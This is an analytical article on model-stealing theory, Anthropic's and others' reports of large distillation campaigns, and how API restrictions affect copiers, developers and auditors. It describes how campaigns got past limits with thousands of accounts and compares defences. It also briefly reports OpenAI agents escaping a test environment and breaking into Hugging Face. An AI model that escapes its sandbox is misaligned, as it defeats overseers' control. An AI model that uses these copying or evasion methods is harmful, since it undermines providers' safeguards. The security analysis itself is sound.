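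Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it can require customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

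Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest models, only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes. Fable 5.2, which has the same capabilities, is open to ordinary customers, but Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days unless it has expressly agreed otherwise. Since October, companies that resell Claude have been able to tell Anthropic which of their own customers sent each request, so that it can restrict one person instead of cutting off the whole reseller. Customers can also restrict their keys to certain internet addresses, which makes a stolen key less useful.

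These checks look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt is harmless by itself, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Liu and Moitra's algorithm would probably be much easier to spot because it sends the same prefix up to a billion times, keeps one token of each reply, and mostly queries text that no customer would write. Nobody has reported such traffic, and the prices above make it unlikely that anyone will try the algorithm on a large model.

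### What copiers do instead

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's replies. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it published larger figures for five companies, including two of the original three.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | – |
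| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | – |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | – |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
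| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their campaigns ran for the full three months.

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges exceed the number of queries the formula gives for the 10-digit code, but are about 500 times too few for the list of commands. For 100 tokens of ordinary text, even the lenient estimate of 10^18 queries is more than six billion times Alibaba's total.

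Rate limits would have done little to stop these campaigns. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one every 100 seconds per account. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account. By comparison, OpenAI allows 500 requests a minute for GPT-6 Astra on its lowest paid tier.

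Anthropic caught the companies by linking accounts to one another and to people. DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers. It also matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans and found the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

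These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions, and it has an interest in them because it supports US export controls on advanced chips and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story. The September figures also overlap with earlier ones. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Most of that period falls within the three months covered by the September figures.

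Google and OpenAI also said in February that Chinese companies were harvesting their models, according to Lawfare. In September, three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the international brand of Zhipu, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets and said the campaigns involved billions of tokens across millions of requests.

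Some of the agencies' dates are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose version name includes a date in late September. R1 came out in early 2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions, but the advisory is weak evidence of exactly which replies were used to train which model.

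The agencies recommend that providers look for new accounts that use their maximum allowance at once, and for subscriptions with far more usage than their price would suggest. They also suggest subtly altering replies to suspected distillers.

### Why distillation needs no oracle

Ordinary distillation trains a model that can already write, called the student, to give the stronger model's replies a higher probability. A 1,000-token reply provides 1,000 prefixes, each with the token that came next. Because the stronger model wrote those prefixes itself, the copier never has to submit an unlikely prefix or draw a second reply to the same prompt.

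To copy the filter that answers "spam" or "fine", a copier needs up to 2,500 replies per email to estimate the probability of "spam" with a standard error of 0.01. If each email is 500 tokens long, the input costs about $5 per email at the price of Opus 5.5, or about $50,000 for 10,000 emails. Sending each email once would cost about $20 in total, plus a little for the answers and any reasoning. The student would then have one random answer per email instead of a probability, but similar emails would help it learn the boundary between "spam" and "fine".

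Distillers can also use data that would be useless to Liu and Moitra's copier. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it could not choose the prompts or the prefixes. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Liu and Moitra's proof fails if the model changes partway through, but a distiller gets better examples from the newer model.

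At $20 per million output tokens, Alibaba's 151 million replies would cost about $6 million, assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per reply, which is only a guess.

But this method gives the copier no guarantee of an accurate copy. The student may be too small to imitate the stronger model, training may not find the best imitation, and nothing limits the error on prompts unlike those in the collection. A student trained on random examples of noisy parity, for instance, would have to learn it from passive samples alone.

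Total variation distance is also a poor measure of what distillers want. Suppose 60% of the stronger model's replies contain "perhaps", and the student always writes "maybe" instead. The distance between them is at least 0.6, but their answers could be equally useful. A copier with a stealing guarantee would also copy the model's refusals, which a distiller can leave out of the training data. Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to models that others distil from Claude.

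### How much capability the examples transfer

Anthropic's counts do not show how many examples a copier needs, because not every exchange became a training example, and one exchange may be a short answer or a long programming session. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges from Zhipu in a pipeline that cleaned up Claude's reasoning for training. Zhipu's total was more than three million exchanges, most of them used for cleaning data. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training infrastructure. DeepSeek had earlier used Claude to grade answers so that another model could learn from the scores.

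In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation can give a model "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The campaigns ranged from 400,000 to 151 million exchanges, so "fewer" could mean very different numbers. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when its training examples contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning ability carrying over between subjects.

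Anthropic gave no scores or numbers of examples with either finding. Turning them into a rate would require training the same student model on several different numbers of Claude's replies and testing each version on tasks it had not seen. The rate can't be worked out from the Chinese companies' released models, because each company also used its own data, methods and computing power. For example, Anthropic says that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but nobody outside Alibaba can compare those models with versions trained without Claude's replies.

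## Which restrictions break the guarantee, and what they cost ordinary users

Providers have removed or limited most of the features that would make a commercial API behave like a conditional sampling oracle. Some of these restrictions remove an assumption that the stealing proofs need. Others only raise the copier's bill or don't affect the proof. The bill may rise polynomially, growing moderately with the length of the text, the vocabulary and the required accuracy, or exponentially, with every extra token multiplying it.

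The table shows whether each restriction breaks the guarantee in Liu and Moitra's theorem, which requires only samples. It also shows the answer for the theorem of Golowich and colleagues, which requires log-probabilities, where that answer is different.

| Restriction | Condition it removes | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No prefill and no raw endpoint | The API accepts any prefix | Exponential rise with the length of the reply; harmless if the reply is one token |
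| Temperature fixed at 1 | None, unless the server also truncates | Harmless |
| No log-probabilities | None for the sampling theorem; the oracle itself for the log-probability theorem | Polynomial rise for the first; the second no longer applies |
| Hidden reasoning, if the copier wants only the answers | Replies follow the model's distribution after the prefix | Assumption fails if the server continues a partial answer after fresh reasoning; exponential rise if the copier discards replies instead |
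| Hidden reasoning, if the copier wants the reasoning too | The API accepts any prefix | Assumption fails |
| Checks on edited history | Any prefix, which encryption had already removed | Harmless for a copy of the answers; no further loss for a copy of the reasoning |
| Watermark with a fixed key | Replies follow the model's own distribution | Assumption fails for the model; may hold for the watermarked service |
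| Rate limits | The API answers enough queries | Harmless on paper; decisive for long texts |

With prefill, copying the model that writes ten-digit codes takes about 10^8 queries and $2,000 of output. Without prefill, the copier would probably do better to abandon the algorithm and count how often each whole code appears. If all 10^10 codes are about equally likely, the same rough formula gives 10^12 replies for an error of 0.1, which would cost $200 million at ten tokens each. An eleventh digit would raise the cost with prefill by about a third and multiply the cost without it by eleven, because the first grows polynomially with the length of the code and the second grows exponentially.

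Rate limits don't break the guarantee because they don't change the number of queries, and the proof doesn't depend on speed. In practice, though, they rule out copying ordinary text, which would take millions of years under them.

Some restrictions also overlap. Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers, so prefill alone would not turn its API into an oracle. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 can answer without reasoning, so restoring prefill would bring their APIs close to the oracle, apart from the watermark and the tokenizer.

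### Software that ended with an assistant message

When Anthropic removed prefill, it broke some programs that had only used it by accident. A request counts as prefill whenever its last message has the assistant role, and agent software can produce such a request unintentionally. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) says that this caused "silent failures or malformed requests" in Agno, a framework for building AI agents. Agno's release of 2 April, eight weeks after the launch of Opus 4.6, adds a user message to the end of any such conversation.

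Other products took longer. On 28 May, a user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, reported in *HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model* that Claude could chat but failed whenever it had to create a file. The same action worked with Gemini. Another user replied that updating Antigravity had solved the problem. But a customer who got the same error on 20 June complained in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* that more than 70% of requests failed. In *Discourse AI*, a user said a forum chatbot had worked with Claude 4.5 but returned the prefill error with 4.6.

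These are individual complaints, and the 70% is one customer's estimate. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many requests used prefill before the change, so outsiders can't tell how many developers the change affected.

Some developers used prefill deliberately. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax gives the example of a program that extracts a name by starting Claude's reply with the opening of a data record, so that Claude writes the name next. ProAndMax complains that Anthropic removed the feature with no deprecation period, and offers a small library that turns the prefilled text into an instruction in the system prompt.

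How well the substitutes work depends on what the developer wanted:

- Agno's extra user message suits an agent that only needs Claude to take its next turn. It is worse for a reply that a length limit cut off in mid-sentence, because Claude starts a new message and may repeat or rephrase what it had already written.
- An instruction to begin with certain words usually works, but the developer has to check that Claude followed it.
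- Structured outputs, which Anthropic recommends, are better than prefill for extracting a name. Prefill fixed only the start of the record, whereas structured outputs hold the entire reply to the format. They don't help a novelist who wants Claude to carry on from half a paragraph.

None of these gives a copier the oracle back. The first two add text to the prefix. Structured outputs change the distribution by restricting which tokens the model can write. Suppose a language school places students in one of two courses, A1 or B1, and allows no other reply. Without this restriction, the model starts with "A" half the time and "B" half the time. It follows "A" with "2" nine times in ten, which would place those students in A2, a course the school doesn't offer. It follows "B" with "1" nine times in ten. Among the model's own replies that fit the format, 10% are A1 and 90% are B1. A server that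 only blocks tokens that don't fit will still start with "A" half the time, but must then write "1", so it returns A1 for 50% of requests. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.4. This also affects the school, which places half its students in the beginners' course instead of 10%.

Anthropic has since removed another way of controlling the start of a reply. According to its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, clients can no longer force that model to call a tool, which is a function that the developer's program runs for the model. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same restriction. Anthropic again suggests structured outputs for developers who forced calls to get well-formed data. For those who need a call on every request, its only advice is to say in the prompt when the tool applies, which does not guarantee a call.

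### Temperature 0

Fixing the temperature at 1 doesn't break the guarantee for copiers, but it stops developers from lowering the temperature to make replies more predictable. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, one developer asked how to get "deterministic-ish output" now that Opus 4.7 rejects temperature 0, and argued that the change deserved a deprecation window.

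The same change affected Cursor, a code editor that kept sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 through Amazon's Bedrock service, which rejected the requests. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor's staff called this a bug on their side and could not say when they would fix it. OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 (OpenRouter, 2026). A program that asks for temperature 0 therefore keeps running, and its developer may notice only later that the answers have started to vary.

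Temperature 0 never gave developers complete repeatability. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer fully deterministic generation even to customers who could set the temperature. Developers who can no longer set it have lost a large reduction in variation.

Developers can recover some of the consistency they lose without temperature 0. Suppose an email filter at temperature 1 answers "spam" for a certain message with probability 0.9. One request in ten returns the less likely answer, which would almost never happen at temperature 0. If the developer sends the message five times and takes the majority answer, the less likely answer wins only 0.9% of the time, at five times the price. A copier can use the same method, which is why losing temperature 0 raises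 the number of requests needed for noisy parity only from 40 to 600.

### Probabilities of words the researcher chooses

Without log-probabilities, Liu and Moitra's copier has to estimate probabilities by counting replies, and so does a researcher with a much smaller budget. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Marissa, who forgot her pillow on a camping trip and stuffed an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model understands the physical world, a researcher compares the probability of "leaves", which is unusual but sensible, with that of "water", which is impossible. This requires the exact conditional probability oracle, because the researcher chooses both the prefix and the continuation. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has offered such an oracle since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn or superseded.

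Estimating a rare word's probability by counting replies is expensive. If a model writes "leaves" once in 10,000 replies, seeing it ten times takes about 100,000 replies. At Opus 5.5 prices, that costs $18 for a single 40-token sentence, not including reasoning tokens, and "water" may still not have appeared. The model would also have to continue the sentence directly, which chat models often don't do.

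A cheaper method is to show the model both sentences and ask which is more plausible. But Michaelov and colleagues warn that this instead tests the ability to answer questions about language, and favours larger and more heavily trained models. A comparison of closed and open models could then make the closed ones look better than they are.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), which measures how far an AI agent's choice depends on parts of its context that do not validly support it, ran into the same obstacle. Its main test needs the probability of a chosen target, which closed APIs did not report. The researchers therefore asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether the context supported a proposed action, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token, with and without the invalid parts. Other closed endpoints rejected the request or returned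 no usable probabilities.

For GPT-4o mini, removing the invalid parts shifted the difference between the two log-probabilities by an average of 3.69 in 120 cases that the main test had marked as strongly affected, and by 2.98 in 120 weakly affected cases. The substitute therefore agrees in direction with the main test, but the researchers say the two are not equivalent.

Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use open-weight models where they can. Some hosting companies report log-probabilities for these models, and publicly supported services in the United States and Europe give researchers free access to the models' internal states. Open-weight models can be used to answer questions about language models in general, but not about Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Michaelov and colleagues accept that research on how deployed products affect people has to use those products.

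### Edits that invalidate the reasoning

Preserved thinking, Anthropic's check on edited history, has the most thorough set of replacements. Anthropic lists several common practices in agent software that now cause an error or a dropped block, all of which change something before a block of reasoning.

| What the software did | Anthropic's replacement | What the developer still loses |
|---|---|---|
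| Rebuilt the system prompt for each request, for example with the current time | A system message added at the point where something changes | The ability to overwrite the old instruction |
| Added a reminder after each tool result, then deleted it | A system message that the server stops showing to the model after the next user message | Little, but the software has to keep sending the old copies |
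| Changed the list of tools during a session | Messages that switch tools on and off | Little, since the software can still append newly discovered tools |
| Summarised old turns and kept recent ones word for word | Summaries made on Anthropic's servers | Full control over how the summary is made |
| Deleted one message from the middle | None that keeps the later reasoning | The edit itself |

The last row matters to a developer who wants to remove a mistake or a piece of private information from a long session. Anthropic's server-side editing can clear old tool results or old reasoning according to rules, but it can't remove an arbitrary message. The developer has to delete the message themselves and lose all the reasoning after it.

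Dropping the affected blocks avoids the error, but Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap. It warns that doing so "can significantly increase output tokens", presumably because Claude has to work things out again. Anthropic hasn't said how large the increase is or how many customers edited their histories before the check.

For long conversations, Anthropic recommends replacing the whole conversation with one summary and starting again with no earlier reasoning. This needs no new feature. The company says it performs about as well as more elaborate schemes for most workloads, but has not published the comparison.

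Anthropic also offers the prospect of lower bills, because the API can reuse text it has already processed if the history is unchanged. On Claude Fable 5.1, reading this cached text costs $0.25 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price, according to Anthropic. Resending an unchanged conversation of 100,000 tokens costs about 2.5 cents instead of a dollar. Developers could already get this saving before the check by not editing, so it does not compensate those who had a reason to edit.

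These replacements restore most of the uses that ordinary users lost, but none of the copier's. A client can add instructions, switch tools and shorten the history, but still can't place old reasoning after a different history it chooses. For data records, structured outputs come close to separating ordinary uses from the copier's, and no other substitute does.

### Evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators, who test models for safety or bias, need some of the access that copiers want. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets timely API access as the minimum, preferably with adjustable settings such as reasoning effort and temperature. The newest Claude models fall short of that preference because they don't let users change the temperature.

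According to the same work, providers change settings without warning, swap in weaker or compressed models when their servers are overloaded, and update models during an evaluation, which can invalidate the results so far. It also describes "crushingly low rate limits". The published limits for ordinary customers are not always that low. OpenAI allows 500 requests a minute for GPT-6 Astra on its lowest paid tier, so asking 10,000 questions ten times each takes three hours and 20 minutes if the token limit is high enough. But long agent tasks use far more tokens, and evaluators may be testing models that providers have not yet released to everyone.

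Model changes hurt academic work in particular. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether a model can recognise prime numbers, on which performance changed by as much as 60% when OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. Using a dated model name reduces this risk until the provider retires the model. Anthropic plans to retire Opus 4.5 in January 2027, after which nobody will be able to repeat a prefill experiment on it.

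Users can also blame the model for changes made elsewhere. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in its programming assistant and related products, and said that the API had not changed. A researcher who had tested Claude through the assistant would have measured the effects of those changes as well as the model's behavior.

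A watermark could mislead an auditor who repeats prompts. Suppose an auditor submits the same loan application many times under two names, and the model would approve one name 50% of the time and the other 45%. If the server reuses one seed for every request and the watermark has many rounds, each name's approval rate will be close to 0 or 1. The gap averaged over all seeds is still five percentage points, but with a single seed the auditor would usually see both names treated alike, and occasionally see one nearly always approved and the other nearly always refused. Anthropic has not published enough detail to show whether Claude's watermark behaves like this.

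More queries can sometimes make up for shallow access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it got and how many parameters it had. The results differed by task:

- To estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups, queries and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals.
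- To catch a developer who reports the model's answer to a different input, internal access was decisive.
- To detect lies by four open language models, the first step into the model's hidden layers was crucial, and deeper access added little. When the lies were of a kind the probe had not seen in training, more access did not always help, but more computing power did.

The first two audits used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results may not carry over to commercial models. Goyal and colleagues also note that better probes might do more with the same resources. Still, their finding resembles the verdicts in the table. The fairness auditor can replace internal access with extra queries, and Liu and Moitra's copier can replace log-probabilities with extra samples, but the copier has no practical replacement for prefill.

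### Special access for verified users

Providers that don't want to give everyone deep access can give it to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic already verifies the organisations that use Claude Mythos 5.2 and gives them a less restricted model, but through the same kind of interface. Mythos 5.2 rejects prefill and applies preserved thinking to every account, so verification doesn't restore the access researchers have lost.

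Investigators can get less access than paying customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only external investigation, three researchers worked for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

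Two proposals would make such arrangements more regular. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it and how much time they get. It defines levels that match the access requirements in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The levels are based on public information, so they may not reflect what companies now provide. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors will increasingly need to see inside models, including weights and activations, and reports that companies very rarely allow this now.

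An auditor with the weights has everything the oracle provides and more. A provider could also offer verified researchers a raw completion endpoint with full probabilities, which would restore the tests that Michaelov and colleagues describe. It would also restore the stealing guarantee for anyone in the programme, so the provider would have to rely on contracts and monitoring. For long texts, this adds little risk of a provable copy, because a copier would still need an enormous number of queries. Ordinary distillation through the endpoint is probably the greater risk.

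### Restricting fewer people

Anthropic first applied preserved thinking only to new accounts, so existing customers of Fable 5.1 could keep their software unchanged. But this also exempted any older account that a distiller already controlled, and it burdened honest developers who had just signed up. Anthropic dropped the distinction between new and existing accounts with Fable 5.2.

Limits per account have the opposite weakness. They cost an ordinary customer almost nothing, and the distillation campaigns got round them by using thousands of accounts. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, propose a defence aimed at this case. A server normally uses fresh random numbers for every reply. In their method, it computes the random numbers from the meaning of the question and from how many times the account has asked something similar:

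1. The server sorts the request into a group of questions with similar meanings.
2. It counts how many requests this account has made in that group.
3. It turns the group and the count, together with a secret key, into a seed.
4. It samples the reply from the model's unchanged distribution using that seed.

An account never gets the same seed twice in a group, so its replies are independent draws from the right distribution. But two accounts that ask the same question for the first time get the same seed, and therefore the same reply.

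This leaves the oracle intact for a copier with one account but makes extra accounts useless. A copier who wants to estimate a probability of 0.20 and sends 1,600 requests from one account gets a standard error of 0.01. If the copier spreads them over 100 accounts with 16 requests each, every account returns the same 16 replies, and the standard error is 0.10. The copier therefore has to work at the speed of a single account, which could still copy the ten-digit code in about three months under OpenAI's monthly spending limit.

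Diao and colleagues also prove a bound on the student's generalisation error in ordinary distillation. In the simplest version of their method, with K accounts sending T requests each, the bound shrinks as 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT), so with 100 accounts it is ten times larger than it would be with independent replies. They report that students trained on maths, code and images also did worse in experiments. These results assume that the distiller concentrates on one type of task, so that many of its questions fall into the same groups.

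The method is lossless only under a definition that considers one account at a time. If 30 students each submit the same essay prompt for the first time, all 30 get the same essay. Researchers who pool replies from several accounts would also mistake copies for independent evidence. Even so, the method harms an individual customer less than a watermark with a fixed seed does, because repeated requests from one account stay unbiased.

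### Whether provable copying is the right threat

Theorists and engineers who study copying disagree about what a provider should worry about. Liu and Moitra see the rank of a distribution as a useful proxy for how hard a model is to steal, similar to measures of learning difficulty in other fields. Golowich and colleagues say that earlier provable results covered models too simple to write meaningful language, and regard low logit rank as far more realistic. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), which studies how to recover the weights of simplified language models, is more cautious. It describes its analysis as having no immediate implications, but expresses hope that such work can help identify weak points in APIs.

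In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) considers a much cheaper attack, in which a copier trains a student on a few thousand replies costing tens of dollars. Jiang tested nine ways of altering or withholding a model's output, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. Jiang trained the student on 10,000 of the teacher's replies and scored it on maths, programming and conversation, which gave 27 combinations of defence and test.

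In 26 of the 27 cases, the student kept at least 93% of the score it reached with no defence. Having another model paraphrase every reply as freely as possible raised its maths score slightly, from 67.8% to 69.4%. Replacing 30% of the replies with wrong answers lowered its conversation score by only 7%, and would give customers wrong answers to three in ten requests. The only effective defence was to return answers without the worked steps, which cut the maths score to 31.4% but did not lower programming scores.

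The experiment is limited because the teacher and student come from the same family and the student was already capable before the training. Training on bare answers may have taught the student to skip steps it could have worked through itself. If so, a more careful distiller could avoid much of the damage. Jiang also ran the teacher with its hidden reasoning switched off, so the removed steps were part of the visible answer, and an ordinary customer might want to read them. Hiding separate reasoning takes less away from that customer, since the explanation can stay in the answer.

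Jiang's results suggest that a provider who wants to stop distillation should focus on reasoning, where Anthropic has put its checks. Removing prefill, temperature settings or log-probabilities would do little to stop distillers, who can train on ordinary replies without them. Removing prefill does make refusals harder to bypass, but no similar safety argument supports removing temperature 0 or hiding the probability of "leaves".

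The theorems remain relevant for services that return one word, such as a spam filter or a content moderator. A copier can still spend about $5 per email at Opus 5.5 prices, plus the cost of any reasoning, to estimate how likely the filter is to answer "spam". Of the restrictions in the table, only the watermark could bias that estimate. A customer who wants to know this probability would have to pay the same amount, because Claude's API does not report it.
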